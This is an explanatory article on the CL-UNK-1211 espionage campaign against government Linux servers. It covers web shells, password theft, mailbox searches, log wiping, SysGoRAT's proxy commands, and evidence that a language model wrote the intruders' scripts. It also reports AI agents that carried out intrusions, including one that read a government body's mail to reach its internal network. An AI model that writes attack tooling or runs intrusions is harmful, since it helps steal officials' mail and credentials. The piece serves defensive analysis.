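# CL-UNK-1211: the espionage campaign against government Linux servers and the evidence that AI wrote its scripts

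## What was reported, and the terms needed to follow it

CL-UNK-1211 is the name that Unit 42, the research group of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, gave to a set of intrusions into Linux servers of governments and state-affiliated bodies. The intruders collected passwords, tried to copy databases and government mailboxes, and kept their access with planted web programs and custom malware called SysGoRAT. They also used scripts (short programs that automate a task) that Unit 42 thinks a large language model (LLM) wrote. An LLM is an AI system that is trained on text and can write prose and code on request. Unit 42 suspects an LLM because several scripts contained chatty notes explaining the code to whoever had asked for it.

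CL stands for "cluster", a set of intrusions that analysts group by shared tools, infrastructure or methods before they know who is behind them. UNK means the motivation is unknown.

Unit 42 observed the activity between October 2025 and April 2026. Porat and Fakterman (2026) made it public on 15 October 2026 in *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure*. Wider press coverage began on 2 November with The Hacker News' *Government Linux Servers Targeted With SysGoRAT and Suspected AI-Generated Scripts* (2026), which quotes the two researchers at length and repeats most of the technical detail.

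The Hacker News describes the targets broadly, as government entities and "state-affiliated infrastructure", which could include a state-owned utility or a company that hosts a ministry's website. Porat and Fakterman state outright that the campaign focused on Linux, although SysGoRAT can also run on Windows. The intruders wanted the servers' databases and mailboxes, and they wanted to use the mailboxes to get into social media accounts. Social networks send password-reset messages by email, so a person who can read an official's mail can often take over the official's accounts.

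### "AI-powered" or "suspected"

Unit 42 put "AI-Powered" in the title of its report. The Hacker News wrote "suspected" in its headline and "likely" in its text. A day later, Maldonado (2026) used no such qualifier in the title *SysGoRAT, el espía que escribe sus scripts con IA* ("SysGoRAT, the spy that writes its scripts with AI"). The title also implies that the malware itself uses AI, whereas Unit 42 suspects that AI wrote the scripts the intruders used alongside SysGoRAT.

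An attack is AI-assisted if AI wrote or helped to write a tool, regardless of who ran it. It is AI-run if an AI agent carried out the steps. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, read the results and choose its next step. Two campaigns that CrowdStrike and Kaspersky described in the autumn of 2026 were clearly AI-run. In both, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), a person picked the targets and set the goals, and a language model decided which commands to send to the victim's network. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which the human operator stepped in with instructions at decision points.

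Unit 42 left open whether someone copied the CL-UNK-1211 scripts out of a chatbot or an agent put them on the servers. "AI-powered" covers either case, but a reader could easily take it to mean that an agent was involved. "Suspected" and "AI-assisted" fit the published evidence better. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a Unit 42 report of 24 November that shares an author with the October one, does describe campaigns in which attackers deployed autonomous agents.

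### The machines and the language they run

A server is a computer that waits for requests from other computers and responds to them. A public-facing web server accepts requests from anyone on the internet. A ministry's website needs this so that citizens can use it, but it also lets attackers send requests to the same server.

Linux is a free operating system that runs a large part of the world's web servers. CNews' *В Solar 4RAYS выявили опасное для большинства компаний в России шпионское ПО* (2026) quotes Vladimir Dukhanin of the security company Solar as saying that most Russian companies have it on their servers. It suits governments because it has no licence fee, many contractors know how to maintain it, and an agency that runs its own machines keeps its correspondence out of a foreign provider's hands. Websites and email both need a machine that is always on and that outsiders can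 reach, so common hosting packages put the website, the mailboxes and the database on one computer. This saves money, but a fault in a web page can then expose the mail.

At least some of the servers in this campaign seem to have worked that way. The Hacker News reports that the intruders tampered with login pages, searched settings files for mail and database passwords, and counted the messages in mail folders.

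The login pages were in PHP, a programming language for websites. Millions of sites use it, including those built with the publishing system WordPress, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*. When a visitor opens a PHP page, the server runs a small program, which might check a password or fetch a record from the database, and sends back only the resulting page. A typical server runs any PHP file in the website's folders this way, whether the ministry's developer or someone else put it there.

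### An invented intrusion, step by step

Imagine a fisheries ministry whose website has a page where boat owners upload a scan of their licence. The program behind the page should accept only images, but its developer forgot to enforce this. An intruder uploads a small PHP program instead of a scan and opens its address in a browser. The server runs it like any other page. The intruder can now send commands in web requests, and the planted program runs them on the server and returns the output.

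That program is a web shell, a small program planted on a web server that lets an intruder run commands through ordinary web requests. In the ministry's traffic, it looks much like a visitor opening a page. Intruders can plant web shells quickly. In a break-in at an internet provider that Microsoft analysed, they put PHP web shells on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

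The fisheries intruder now looks around and finds a settings file containing the password the website uses to log in to its database. An administrator has used the same password for a second server, so the intruder moves on to that one too. Real cases often follow this order. In March, The Hacker News (2026) described typical attacks by CL-UNK-1068, another of Unit 42's clusters, in which the attackers exploited a web server, installed web shells, moved to other machines and then collected files.

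A web shell is poorly suited to long work because every command needs a new request and the access ends when someone deletes the file. The intruder therefore uses it to install a remote access trojan (RAT), malware that gives an intruder continuing remote control of a computer. The trojan connects to a command-and-control (C2) server, the intruder's own computer, to receive commands and send back stolen data. It opens the connection from inside the ministry's network because the firewall blocks most incoming connections but allows most outgoing ones.

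Such a trojan gives its operator fairly standard capabilities. GoSerpent, which Kaspersky found in attacks on government and diplomatic organisations in Southeast Asia, can open a command prompt, copy files to and from the infected machine, and relay traffic to other computers, according to Biometric Update's *GoSerpent campaign used coordinated malware chain to steal government files*. Relaying traffic lets the intruder reach computers that are not accessible from outside.

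Finally, the intruder adds the trojan to the list of programs that start with the server and hides a second web shell in a folder of old press photographs. Three weeks later the developer finds and repairs the faulty upload page, deletes the first web shell and restarts the server. The trojan starts too and reconnects, and the intruder goes on copying the minister's mail. Security researchers use the term persistence for any arrangement that lets an intruder keep access after a restart, a logout or a partial clean-up.

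Microsoft documented the same problem on real Linux servers where attackers had installed GSocket, a legitimate tool for remote connections. IlSoftware.it's *Hai patchato il server Linux?* reports that updating the website's software or restarting the web server did not remove the attackers.

### How a security company comes to see an intrusion

Much of the evidence comes from sensors, which are programs that a security company's customers install to record what other programs on the computer do and report suspicious events. At the fisheries ministry, a sensor might have detected the web server software launching a command prompt, which an ordinary website seldom needs to do. Unit 42's report on CL-UNK-1068 shows an alert that went off when an attacker tried to exploit a Linux server.

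In other cases, a victim notices something wrong and calls in specialists, whose work is known as incident response. CNews reports that Solar's investigators found a previously unknown Linux backdoor this way at a Russian IT company, where intruders had been copying employees' mail for several months. Solar confirmed one attack and then warned that the malware could threaten every Russian company with Linux servers. That warning is a guess about the malware's reach, and one victim is little evidence for it.

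However a case starts, researchers then collect and analyze the files that the intruders left behind. Malware often contains the address of its C2 server, and that address can lead to others. In an investigation of attacks on Mexico, Unit 42 started with one address that the attackers used for stolen data, found a security certificate there, and used it to find five related internet names, whose wording suggested that the intended targets were federal agencies. In another case, Cisco's research group Talos noticed a compromised computer communicating with a download server whose owners had left its contents open to the public. According to CyberInsider, the server held malware, scripts and a list of roughly 170,000 web addresses to attack.

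It is less clear how Unit 42 first came across CL-UNK-1211. The Hacker News quotes the name of one script, describes the notes inside several others and gives the address built into SysGoRAT, so the researchers almost certainly had the files. Files are better evidence than a list of alerts, but they don't show everything an operator did with them.

A security company's view is also partial because it mainly sees the computers of its own customers and of victims who ask for help. IlSoftware.it makes this point about Microsoft's figures. Detections connected with GSocket rose by 356% between March and August 2026 on machines that run Microsoft's security software, but nobody knows how well that figure applies to Linux servers in general. A government that buys its protection from another company, or has none on its web server, may not appear in such data.

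The dates have the same limit. Kaspersky discovered the GoSerpent campaign in February 2026, found that some of the attacks had been going on since late 2025, and then found versions of the malware from 2021. Similarly, Unit 42's observations of CL-UNK-1211 begin in October 2025, but the intrusions may be older. The observations end in April 2026, which may be when the campaign ended or only when Unit 42 lost sight of it.

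To leave less evidence, the intruders also tried to switch off security software and wipe system logs. They planted false signs of a "red team", a group of testers whom an organisation hires to attack it. An administrator who found these signs might have mistaken the break-in for an authorised exercise and left it alone.

### What the public account leaves out

The Hacker News describes the campaign's targets and methods without giving the number of victims, their countries or how the attackers got in. Its article condenses a Unit 42 report of nearly 5,000 words, so these omissions do not prove that the researchers lack the details or chose to withhold them.

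Unit 42 gave no number of victims, so readers cannot judge the scale of the campaign. "Government entities" could mean three servers in one capital or three hundred around the world. Unit 42 has been more specific about other groups. In February 2026 it reported that a group it calls TGR-STA-1030 had compromised organisations in 37 countries. It also counted at least ten organisations in Southeast Asia as likely victims of CL-STA-1062 within three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Strike Asian Critical Infrastructure with TinyRCT Backdoor* shows that Unit 42 left one of the affected countries unnamed in that case.

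It is fairly normal for a security company not to name the countries affected, because it owes its customers confidentiality and a victim may still be removing the intruders when the report appears. Kaspersky gave a region for GoSerpent but did not name the states or organisations. For CL-UNK-1211, not even the region is given, which removes one of the usual clues to who might have wanted the information.

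It is also unclear how much data the intruders stole. In the passage that The Hacker News quotes, Porat and Fakterman write that the intruders "attempted" to copy databases and mailboxes, which could describe a large theft or a failed one.

The published sequence starts with web shells already on the servers, so it doesn't show how the intruders got in. Other recent cases suggest very different possibilities. The attackers in the Tom's Guide story broke into 24 firewalls by combining newly published flaws in PHP with a flaw in Linux. Help Net Security reports that the operator of one of the AI-run attacks, which targeted a Greek government body, already had a 2022 export from its mail server containing authentication keys that the organisation had probably never replaced. A software update can fix flaws like those in PHP and Linux, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using keys they already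 have.

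## Traces on the servers: web shells, stolen passwords and searched mailboxes

This section partly reconstructs the order of the intruders' steps. The Hacker News puts the password theft after the web shells, and a passage it quotes from Unit 42 puts the search for social media mail after the counting of messages. It gives no times for the rest, and some steps probably overlapped. For example, an intruder may wipe the logs and return later to search another mailbox.

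### Web shells and what they allow

The intruders used both open-source and custom PHP web shells. Anyone can download an open-source web shell, and the better ones come with a control program that lets the intruder browse the server's files and query its databases from a menu. Unit 42 found two well-known examples, GodZilla and a variation of AntSword, in the CL-UNK-1068 intrusions. Security companies have studied such tools for years and can often detect them. A custom web shell is more likely to go unnoticed and can be written in a few lines of PHP. The Hacker News does not name the open-source web shells in CL-UNK-1211 or describe the custom ones, so its readers cannot compare them with those of other campaigns.

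A web shell leaves a file in the website's folders and, for each request, a line in the web server's log. That line normally gives the time, the visitor's network address and the page, but not the data sent with the request, where many web shells carry their commands. An investigator may therefore find that someone opened the same odd page 400 times in one night without learning what they did there. A sensor can show part of what they did if it recorded which programs the web server started.

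Porat and Fakterman describe the reconnaissance as "extensive". Reconnaissance on a server means finding out which user accounts exist, what software is running, which websites and databases the machine holds and which other machines it can reach. The intruders used PHP scripts and shell scripts (lists of Linux commands) for this, including some that Unit 42 suspects an LLM wrote. The Hacker News reports that they counted mail but gives few other details of what they looked up.

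A web shell has only the rights of the website that hosts it. On a well-configured server, those rights do not cover other people's mailboxes, the system logs or the security software. An intruder usually needs the rights of the administrator account, called "root" on Linux, to access them. The intruders went after all three, so they either had root rights on some of the servers or were trying to manage without them.

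The Hacker News does not report how the attackers might have become root. Intruders in other recent cases tried to exploit flaws in the kernel, the core of the Linux system. TecnoAndroid's *GSocket, gli hacker restano nei server Linux anche dopo le patch* reports that some of those who installed GSocket tried a flaw known as Dirty Frag. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* reports that the attackers who broke into 24 firewalls used another, Fragnesia. Exploits can be unreliable. Kfir Fleischer of Dream, the security company that investigated the firewall attacks, told Cybernews that only about 10% of attempts with the PHP flaws succeeded, even against a device whose software the attackers could study beforehand. An administrator's password works until someone changes it, which gives intruders a good reason to look for passwords on a server they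 have already broken into.

### Three ways of collecting passwords

The credential theft methods that The Hacker News lists are old. They rely on the normal behaviour of Linux and PHP, so no software update would have stopped them. Porat and Fakterman nevertheless call the credential theft "advanced" in the summary of their report.

One method was to replace a file named .bashrc. On most Linux systems, people type commands into a program called Bash. Each user has a .bashrc file in their home folder, which holds personal settings such as abbreviations for long commands. Bash runs this file whenever the user opens a new command-line session, which on most systems includes logging in from another computer. Few people look at the file after setting it up, and an ordinary folder listing omits it because its name begins with a dot.

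The intruders' version contained a command to steal passwords. The Hacker News does not explain how the command worked. Bash runs .bashrc after the user has logged in, so the command could not catch the login password, but it could catch passwords typed later in the session, for example to gain root's rights temporarily or to connect to a second server. Malicious code of this type often puts a fake program in front of a real one that asks for a password.

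This method catches administrators, developers and outside contractors, but not officials who only read email, because they never open a command line on the server. It works only on users whose own .bashrc the intruder has replaced, which requires permission to change files in the user's home folder. Root has this permission everywhere. Many hosting companies run each website under its owner's account, and there a web shell may be able to change the owner's .bashrc without further rights.

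The altered .bashrc stays on the disk, where an investigator can compare it with a backup. If the intruder has replaced the whole file, the user's own aliases also stop working, which an attentive user might notice. However, an altered .bashrc does not always indicate password theft. TecnoAndroid reports that the GSocket intruders used shell startup files to keep their access, since the commands in them run again at the next session.

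The intruders also added code to PHP login pages. When an official logs in to a website, the browser encrypts the password before sending it, and a properly built site stores it only in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. But the PHP program behind the login page needs the readable password to check it. Code inserted there can copy the password and then let the login go ahead, so the official notices nothing. A long, complicated password gives no protection against this. A one-time code from a phone would help, because the intruder could not log in with the password alone.

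According to The Hacker News, the intruders wanted administrators' credentials from these pages. A website administrator can usually change the site's content and create new accounts but may have no command-line access, so the login pages could capture the passwords of people whom the .bashrc method missed. In principle, the added code could copy the password of everyone who logged in through the page. The Hacker News does not say which login pages the intruders changed. A webmail page could yield the whole staff's passwords, far more than the handful from a page for editing the ministry's news.

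The changed page is evidence, and an investigator can compare it with a clean copy of the same software. If the added code writes the passwords to a file on the server, that file may show which accounts the intruders captured, but if it sends them to another computer, it may leave only a record of outgoing connections. A routine update of the website's software can overwrite the changed page, which ends the theft but also destroys the evidence.

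The remaining method was to search the server for passwords already stored there in readable form. The intruders looked in configuration files (the settings files of programs) and command-history files for passwords to email accounts, databases and SMTP, the system that servers use to send mail. Settings files that contain passwords, like the one at the fisheries ministry, are common because a website has to log in to its database many times an hour with nobody there to type the password. A web shell can read these files if the website can, as it can any other file.

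History files can also contain passwords. Bash saves the commands each user types so that the user can repeat them. Some programs accept a password as part of the command, and an administrator in a hurry may type it that way. The password then stays in the file, often for months, until newer commands push it out.

Passwords found in configuration files mostly belong to programs, while those in history files mostly belong to the people who maintain the server. People change a program's password less often because they have to edit every file that contains it, and a mistake takes the website offline. That can make it more useful to an intruder. With a stolen SMTP password, an intruder could also send mail from the ministry's address, although The Hacker News does not report that anyone did so.

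Searching files leaves very little evidence, because reading a file does not change its contents and most Linux systems update the time of last access only occasionally. An investigator has to rely on the search script, if the intruder left it on the disk, or on a sensor that recorded the search as it ran. The Hacker News reported similar behavior in the CL-UNK-1068 intrusions, where the attackers tried to take settings and program files from the website folder of Windows servers, probably to find credentials or flaws. They also took spreadsheets and browser histories. The published description of CL-UNK-1211 does not mention a similar search for office documents.

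The Hacker News says the intruders used the three methods, without the word "attempted" that it uses elsewhere. But it gives no number of stolen passwords and no example of an account they entered with one. The changed files and the searches are evidence that the intruders tried to collect passwords in these ways, but a planted trap may capture no passwords if no administrator logs in before someone removes it.

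### Databases

An intruder with a database password can look up single records or make a "dump", a copy of the entire database in one file. The intruders tried to dump databases that Porat and Fakterman call "sensitive". The passage The Hacker News quotes does not describe their contents, and a government website's database could hold anything from press releases to passport applications.

According to Help Net Security, the intruders in the attacks on educational institutions that Kaspersky investigated moved between machines, collected credentials from several of them and exported a database in less than an hour. Evidence of a finished database dump would be a large new file on the server or an outgoing transfer of about the right size. The command that starts a dump doesn't show that it finished, because a wrong password or a full disk could have made it fail.

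The published evidence on the databases in CL-UNK-1211 shows only attempts, and even very good evidence can leave open whether an attempt succeeded. Cybernews reports that Dream recovered the firewall attackers' own logs, their exploit tools and about 40 scripts that they used after breaking in. Dream could establish that the attackers had stolen credentials from the organisation's central user directory, but not whether they had also created secret accounts and stolen signing keys.

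### The search through the mail

The intruders listed the contents of a directory, /var/qmail/mailnames, and counted the messages in particular mail folders. The path suggests that at least one of the servers ran Plesk, a commercial control panel that hosting companies and small IT departments can use to manage websites, mailboxes and databases on one machine. It is weaker evidence for qmail, a mail server program from the 1990s, because a plain qmail installation does not keep mail there, and Plesk uses the path even if the server runs a different mail program, Postfix.

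The path is the only evidence for Plesk, which The Hacker News does not mention. Plesk would fit the other known details of the intrusions, since a Plesk server often hosts PHP websites alongside mailboxes. Other intruders also target such machines. TecnoAndroid reports that 87.1% of the GSocket incidents in Microsoft's data involved web applications and hosting. PHP applications and servers with cPanel, a competitor of Plesk, made up 63.9%.

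Plesk arranges the directory by internet domain and then by mailbox, so a listing gives the intruder the email addresses on the server. It also stores each message as a separate file, so the intruder can count the messages in a mailbox without opening them. The count suggests which mailboxes are heavily used and roughly how much there would be to copy.

After the counting, the intruders deployed a PHP script named search_social.php. Unit 42 explains that it searched email headers for certain keywords and displayed the results "in a user-friendly format". Headers are the lines at the top of a message that give its sender, recipient, date and subject. They are enough to identify mail from social networks, which send messages from recognisable addresses. The script also showed the exact file for its results, which suits a system that stores each message in a separate file. The readable layout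 suggests that a person planned to read the results in a browser.

The Hacker News does not explain how the mail would have helped the intruders get into social media accounts, so the following is inference. They would most likely have used password resets. An old notification from a social network would show them that a minister's account there uses this email address. Reset links usually expire within hours or days, so the intruders would have to request a new one and open it when it arrived. Some networks also email a login code when someone signs in from an unfamiliar device, and the intruders could read that too.

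Either trick requires access to the mailbox when the message arrives, so an older copy would not be enough. This may be one reason the intruders worked so hard to keep their access, using several web shells and SysGoRAT. The plan could still fail if a network sends its codes to the owner's phone, or if the intruder does not delete a reset message before the owner sees it and raises the alarm.

It is unclear how far the intruders got. They deployed the search script, and it worked, judging by Unit 42's description of its output. The copying of the mailboxes is again described as "attempted", and The Hacker News does not report that they took over any social media accounts.

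Stealing mail with scripts is common in espionage. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), a joint warning issued in October by ten agencies from seven countries, describes intruders who used scripts to copy emails and credentials from organisations around the world. Nothing published connects these intruders with CL-UNK-1211.

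Stolen mail can also give intruders access to other computers. The AI agent that attacked a Greek government body read the body's mailboxes and found settings for its VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use to work from outside. Help Net Security reports that a user had sent these settings by email. The agent combined them with a key that, according to the operator, came from an older leak, and reached the internal network. If the CL-UNK-1211 intruders did copy whole mailboxes, they may have obtained similar access details as well as a way into someone's social media.

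### Removing the evidence

The intruders used reverse shells that existed only in the server's memory. A reverse shell makes the server connect to the intruder's computer and give the intruder a command line on the server. The connection gets past the firewall because it is outgoing, like a remote access trojan's.

A program normally starts from a file on the disk, which investigators can find weeks later, sometimes after someone has deleted it. A program that exists only in memory disappears when it ends or when the server restarts, so an administrator who restarts a suspicious server as a first precaution may erase the best evidence of what happened. Some traces can survive elsewhere, such as a firewall's record of the connection or a sensor's record of the program. Unit 42 must have had such a record, or the script that started the shells, since it knows that the intruders used the shells.

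Other groups use different methods to leave less on the disk. Cisco Talos reports that a group it calls UAT-10147 used web shells in memory. Infosecurity Magazine reports that TinyRCT, malware used by the cluster CL-STA-1062, can erase itself on command from its operator. In such cases, investigators who arrive late may find signs of an intrusion but no malware on the server.

The intruders also tried to disable endpoint protection, the security software that runs on the server itself and often includes the sensor. The software would have recorded a failed attempt and everything that followed, but a successful one would have ended the record of their actions. Unit 42 therefore probably knows most about the servers where the attempts failed. The Hacker News mentions "attempts" without saying how many worked, and the successful ones would be the hardest to count. UAT-10147 used more elaborate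 methods. According to Cisco Talos, it neutralised security software with a driver that it brought along and hid its presence with a rootkit, malware that changes what the operating system reports as running. The Hacker News mentions neither technique in connection with CL-UNK-1211.

The intruders also tried to wipe system logs, according to The Hacker News, as part of an effort that included leaving false signs of a red team. Linux keeps separate logs of logins, system events and web requests, and it isn't clear which of them the intruders targeted. An empty log is suspicious, and an abrupt gap shows roughly when someone was at work, but the details are lost unless the server had been sending copies to another machine. The most serious loss would be the web server's log from the first day, which would contain the request that planted the first web shell. Without it, the administrators may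 not find out which weakness the intruders used, and may put the cleaned server back online without fixing it.

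## Analysis of the malware: what SysGoRAT can do

When an intruder wipes a server's logs, much of the record of what happened there is lost. Analysts who have a copy of the malware can still study it months later to learn how it works.

Analysts can read a piece of malware without running it, or run it on an isolated computer and watch which files it changes and which addresses it contacts. Both methods show what the malware can do, but not which of those capabilities an intruder used on a particular victim.

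ZynorRAT, a trojan for Linux and Windows that appeared in July 2025, illustrates the difference between what malware can do and what its operator has done with it. *ZynorRAT technical analysis* (Rizzo, 2025) identified functions for copying files, listing folders and taking screenshots, a task made easier by the readable names the developer had left on them. To learn what the operator had done, the security company Sysdig monitored the automated Telegram account through which ZynorRAT received its commands. After more than ten days, the operator wrote to the account, and Sysdig then retrieved the earlier messages. They included requests for screenshots and an attempt to gain root privileges. Many of the screenshots probably came from the operator's own test machines, so a command in the record did not always mean there was a victim.

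Sellers' claims are weaker evidence than either. Help Net Security's *KGB RAT trojan packs webcam spying, password theft and a “fun” menu* (2026) separates the functions that the developers of one Windows trojan advertise from those that the company Group-IB saw in its tests. Group-IB confirmed that KGB RAT records keystrokes, for example, while the theft of passwords saved in browsers is a function the developers advertise.

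The Hacker News reports that the intruders deployed SysGoRAT and lists the commands it accepts, but it does not report which commands they sent or how many servers ran the trojan. Records from the C2 server could show this, as could data from a sensor that recorded SysGoRAT starting other programs.

### One program for Linux and Windows

SysGoRAT's developers wrote it in Go, a programming language from Google. Go's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, can produce Linux and Windows versions from largely the same code. Only the parts that deal directly with the operating system have to differ. For instance, SysGoRAT passes the operator's commands to the standard shell on Linux and to the command prompt on Windows.

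A Go program also packs nearly everything it needs into one file, so an intruder can copy it to a server and run it without installing anything else. The drawback is that the file is large. ZynorRAT's was almost 10 MB, which Rizzo considered normal for Go.

The Hacker News reports that SysGoRAT has persistence methods for both Linux and Windows. In this respect it seems more finished than ZynorRAT, whose Windows version relied for persistence on commands that exist only on Linux. In a campaign against Linux servers, a Windows version would be useful once the intruders reached the staff's office computers. The developers may also have built it for other operations.

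The Hacker News does not describe the persistence methods, but they may resemble those of older Go trojans. Intezer's *HabitsRAT Used to Target Linux and Windows Servers* describes one that sets up persistence as soon as it runs. It copies itself under the name of a genuine system component and, on Linux, registers as a service, a program that the system starts and supervises automatically. Another, ZynorRAT, poses as an audio service, and Linux restarts it ten seconds after it stops.

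ZynorRAT installs persistence only when its operator asks for it. SysGoRAT also has a command for this, so some copies may have run without persistence. A restart would have stopped those copies, and an investigator would have found no startup entry for them.

### The connection to the C2 server

SysGoRAT communicates with its C2 server over WebSocket. A WebSocket connection starts with a request similar to the one a browser sends for a web page, but it then stays open so that either side can send data at any time. Chat services use it to deliver messages without the browser having to check for them every few seconds.

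A trojan's operator gets the same convenience, because commands arrive at once and typing into a remote shell feels much like sitting at the machine. If malware only checks in at intervals, its operator has to wait for the next check-in. AVERAT, which the company Rapid7 found on network devices in Taiwan, contacts its C2 server every 10 to 12 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Backdoors Target Telecoms, Masquerade as Email Traffic*.

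However, a connection that stays open for hours may attract attention. Paubox's *GOVERSHELL malware marks AI powered shift in state backed espionage* describes a malware family that gained a WebSocket version in July 2025 and, two months later, a version that checked in at random intervals.

SysGoRAT connects to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. A port is a number that identifies which program on the receiving computer should handle a connection. Firewalls commonly allow outgoing connections to port 443 because servers need them to fetch updates and exchange data with other websites. SysGoRAT's traffic may not stand out to an administrator who sees only addresses, ports and amounts of data. The port number doesn't prove that SysGoRAT encrypts its traffic, and The Hacker News does not discuss encryption.

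AVERAT's developers chose a different port for a similar reason. Their malware runs on devices that filter mail, so it uses the mail port and begins each connection with genuine mail commands. Rapid7 found that these connections were indistinguishable from the devices' normal work in traffic records.

The address of SysGoRAT's C2 server is hardcoded. This is simple, but anyone with a copy of the program can find the address, and a ministry that blocks it cuts that copy off. Intruders who use GSocket avoid this problem by sending their traffic through a public relay service. IntelFusions' *Hackers keep Linux server access after the bug is patched* (2026) explains that this leaves no attacker's server to block. GoSerpent, the trojan that Kaspersky found in Southeast Asia, receives its C2 address in encrypted form when it starts, so the program file alone does not necessarily reveal it.

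A fixed address is not necessarily a beginner's mistake, though. Three versions of AVERAT also had one, but the addresses belonged to hacked devices in Taiwan, including a video recorder.

### The seven types of command

The first type runs a single command on the infected machine and returns the result. This alone lets the operator do nearly everything, since Linux has commands for reading files, downloading programs and deleting logs. As with a web shell, the operator is limited to what the account running SysGoRAT has permission to do.

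A second type, "control", covers four functions: opening an interactive shell, taking a screenshot, sending a file to the C2 server and installing persistence. The command that steals files is called "download", which describes the transfer from the operator's side.

Unlike a single command, an interactive shell stays open and keeps its state from one command to the next. It also lets the operator respond to prompts, such as a password request, which helps when using stolen credentials to connect from one server to another. The Hacker News says that a separate command type, "shell_input", creates an interactive session, but its name suggests that it sends the operator's typing to a shell that is already open.

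The screenshot function is odd in a campaign against web servers, because most have no desktop to capture. It would be more useful on an official's computer, but it is weak evidence of the developers' plans because such functions are easy to add. ZynorRAT's developer, for example, took one from a free software library.

Another type lists the contents of a folder. An operator could also do this with an ordinary command, but a separate function can return the list in the same format on Linux and Windows, which makes it easier to display in a control program.

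The remaining three types open a connection to another computer, pass data along it and close it. They turn the infected server into a proxy, a machine that relays traffic between two others.

### Following one proxied connection

Suppose the fisheries ministry keeps its personnel records on a second server. That server has no public internet address, and the firewall blocks outside connections to it. The ministry's web server can reach it because both are on the internal network. SysGoRAT is running on the web server and has already opened its WebSocket connection to the C2 server.

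The operator starts a database program at home and points it at the C2 server. The C2 server sends SysGoRAT the "proxy_connect" command with the internal address of the personnel server. SysGoRAT opens an ordinary network connection from the web server to that address. The firewall at the edge of the ministry's network does not block this connection, because the connection does not pass through it.

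The operator's program then sends a login request through the C2 server and the open WebSocket connection to SysGoRAT, which passes it to the personnel server. The reply takes the same route back. The "proxy_data" command handles traffic in both directions until the operator finishes and "proxy_close" ends the session.

The personnel server records a login from the web server, which may look routine. The operator's database program is never saved to the ministry's disks, so investigators cannot find it there. The only connection visible from outside is the outgoing one to port 443.

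Even with the proxy, the operator still needs a valid password or a flaw in the personnel server, and a second firewall between the two servers could block the connection. The password searches in this campaign would have made the proxy more useful, because the settings files that the intruders searched for passwords often also name an internal database server.

SysGoRAT can connect to any target the operator chooses, including computers on the internet. An intruder could therefore attack another organisation and leave the ministry's address in the victim's logs. GoSerpent's proxy can hide the attackers' addresses in the same way, according to *GoSerpent*, Kaspersky's technical report on Securelist.

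There is evidence that intruders moved inward this way in the October attacks on firewalls. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* quotes Dream, which had the attackers' logs, as finding that the intruders tunnelled from a compromised firewall into the internal network within hours and broke into another server. The published account of CL-UNK-1211 contains no comparable record of a proxied connection.

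### How unusual SysGoRAT is

ZynorRAT and GoSerpent are useful comparisons because they come from very different settings. Rizzo thinks ZynorRAT was the unfinished work of a single developer who intended to sell it, whereas GoSerpent is an established espionage tool. The table compares the functions in the published command lists.

| Function | SysGoRAT | ZynorRAT | GoSerpent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands | Yes | Yes | Through its shell |
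| Interactive shell | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| List a folder | Yes | Yes | Through its shell |
| Copy files from the victim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy files to the victim | No separate command | No separate command | Yes |
| Take screenshots | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| List and stop running programs | No separate command | Yes | No separate command |
| Relay traffic as a proxy | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
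| Install persistence on command | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

Every function of SysGoRAT appears in ZynorRAT, GoSerpent or both. Its proxy and interactive shell make it better suited than ZynorRAT to moving through an organisation's network, but GoSerpent also had both features. Its use of WebSocket is not new in espionage, since Stowaway, a tool that GoSerpent's operators started using in May 2026, can use it too.

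Go is just as ordinary a choice. *Klingon RAT holding on for dear life* (Robinson, 2021) already described Go trojans as a growing threat. Developers can adapt existing code. For example, Cato Networks (2026) found malware based on Rshell, a free Go framework for controlling computers with different operating systems. Criminals can also rent a trojan such as KGB RAT, which costs as little as $150 a month but runs only on Windows.

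Some espionage malware has many more commands than SysGoRAT. SprySOCKS, which a China-aligned group uses on Linux and Windows, has more than 30 (Mascellino, 2026, *SprySOCKS Backdoor Expands From Linux to Windows*). However, the number of commands is a poor measure of what malware can do, because a single command that runs arbitrary commands covers most needs. Intruders can also add tools later. GoSerpent's operators typically waited several days before using it to install separate programs that collected documents and passwords. In CL-UNK-1211, PHP scripts did some of this specialised work, including searching for mail from social networks.

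How well a trojan avoids detection may show its quality more clearly than what it can do. When ZynorRAT's developer uploaded it to a public scanning service, 22 of 66 security products flagged it, and only 16 flagged a new upload two days later. *Mikedor*, by akajhon, describes a Go trojan aimed at Brazil's financial sector that carried a valid digital signature from a front company and scored 0 out of 100 for suspicious behaviour in an automated test. The Hacker News gives no such results for SysGoRAT. Porat and Fakterman call the campaign's malware "custom", and being custom may have helped it escape products that look for known files, but its functions alone are not evidence of an unusually skilled or well-funded developer.

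### Whether AI wrote SysGoRAT

The Hacker News does not report any suspicion that AI wrote SysGoRAT. It says the attackers used language models or agents to generate "payloads", a broad term for code that does an attacker's work, which could include a trojan. However, the only specific products of AI it names as likely are PHP and shell scripts. None of SysGoRAT's seven command types queries a language model, so there is also no sign that the trojan itself uses AI, although the headline by Maldonado implied that it does.

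The suspicion of AI authorship therefore concerns the scripts, but a developer could still have had help from AI with SysGoRAT. PHP and shell scripts are stored as readable text, including any comments, whereas Go's compiler discards comments when it builds a program. If a language model had added similarly chatty comments to SysGoRAT's source code, they would not appear in the finished file.

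## Notes left in the scripts: do they show that AI wrote them?

A comment is text in a program that the computer skips. Programmers write comments to explain tricky code to whoever maintains it later.

In a passage that The Hacker News quotes, Unit 42 says the comments in several CL-UNK-1211 scripts were conversational notes rather than normal developer documentation. It says they explained the code, and the reasoning behind it, step by step to the operator who had given the initial instructions. According to Unit 42, the presence of these notes "suggests" that someone copied the code directly from a model's answer or that an AI agent deployed it.

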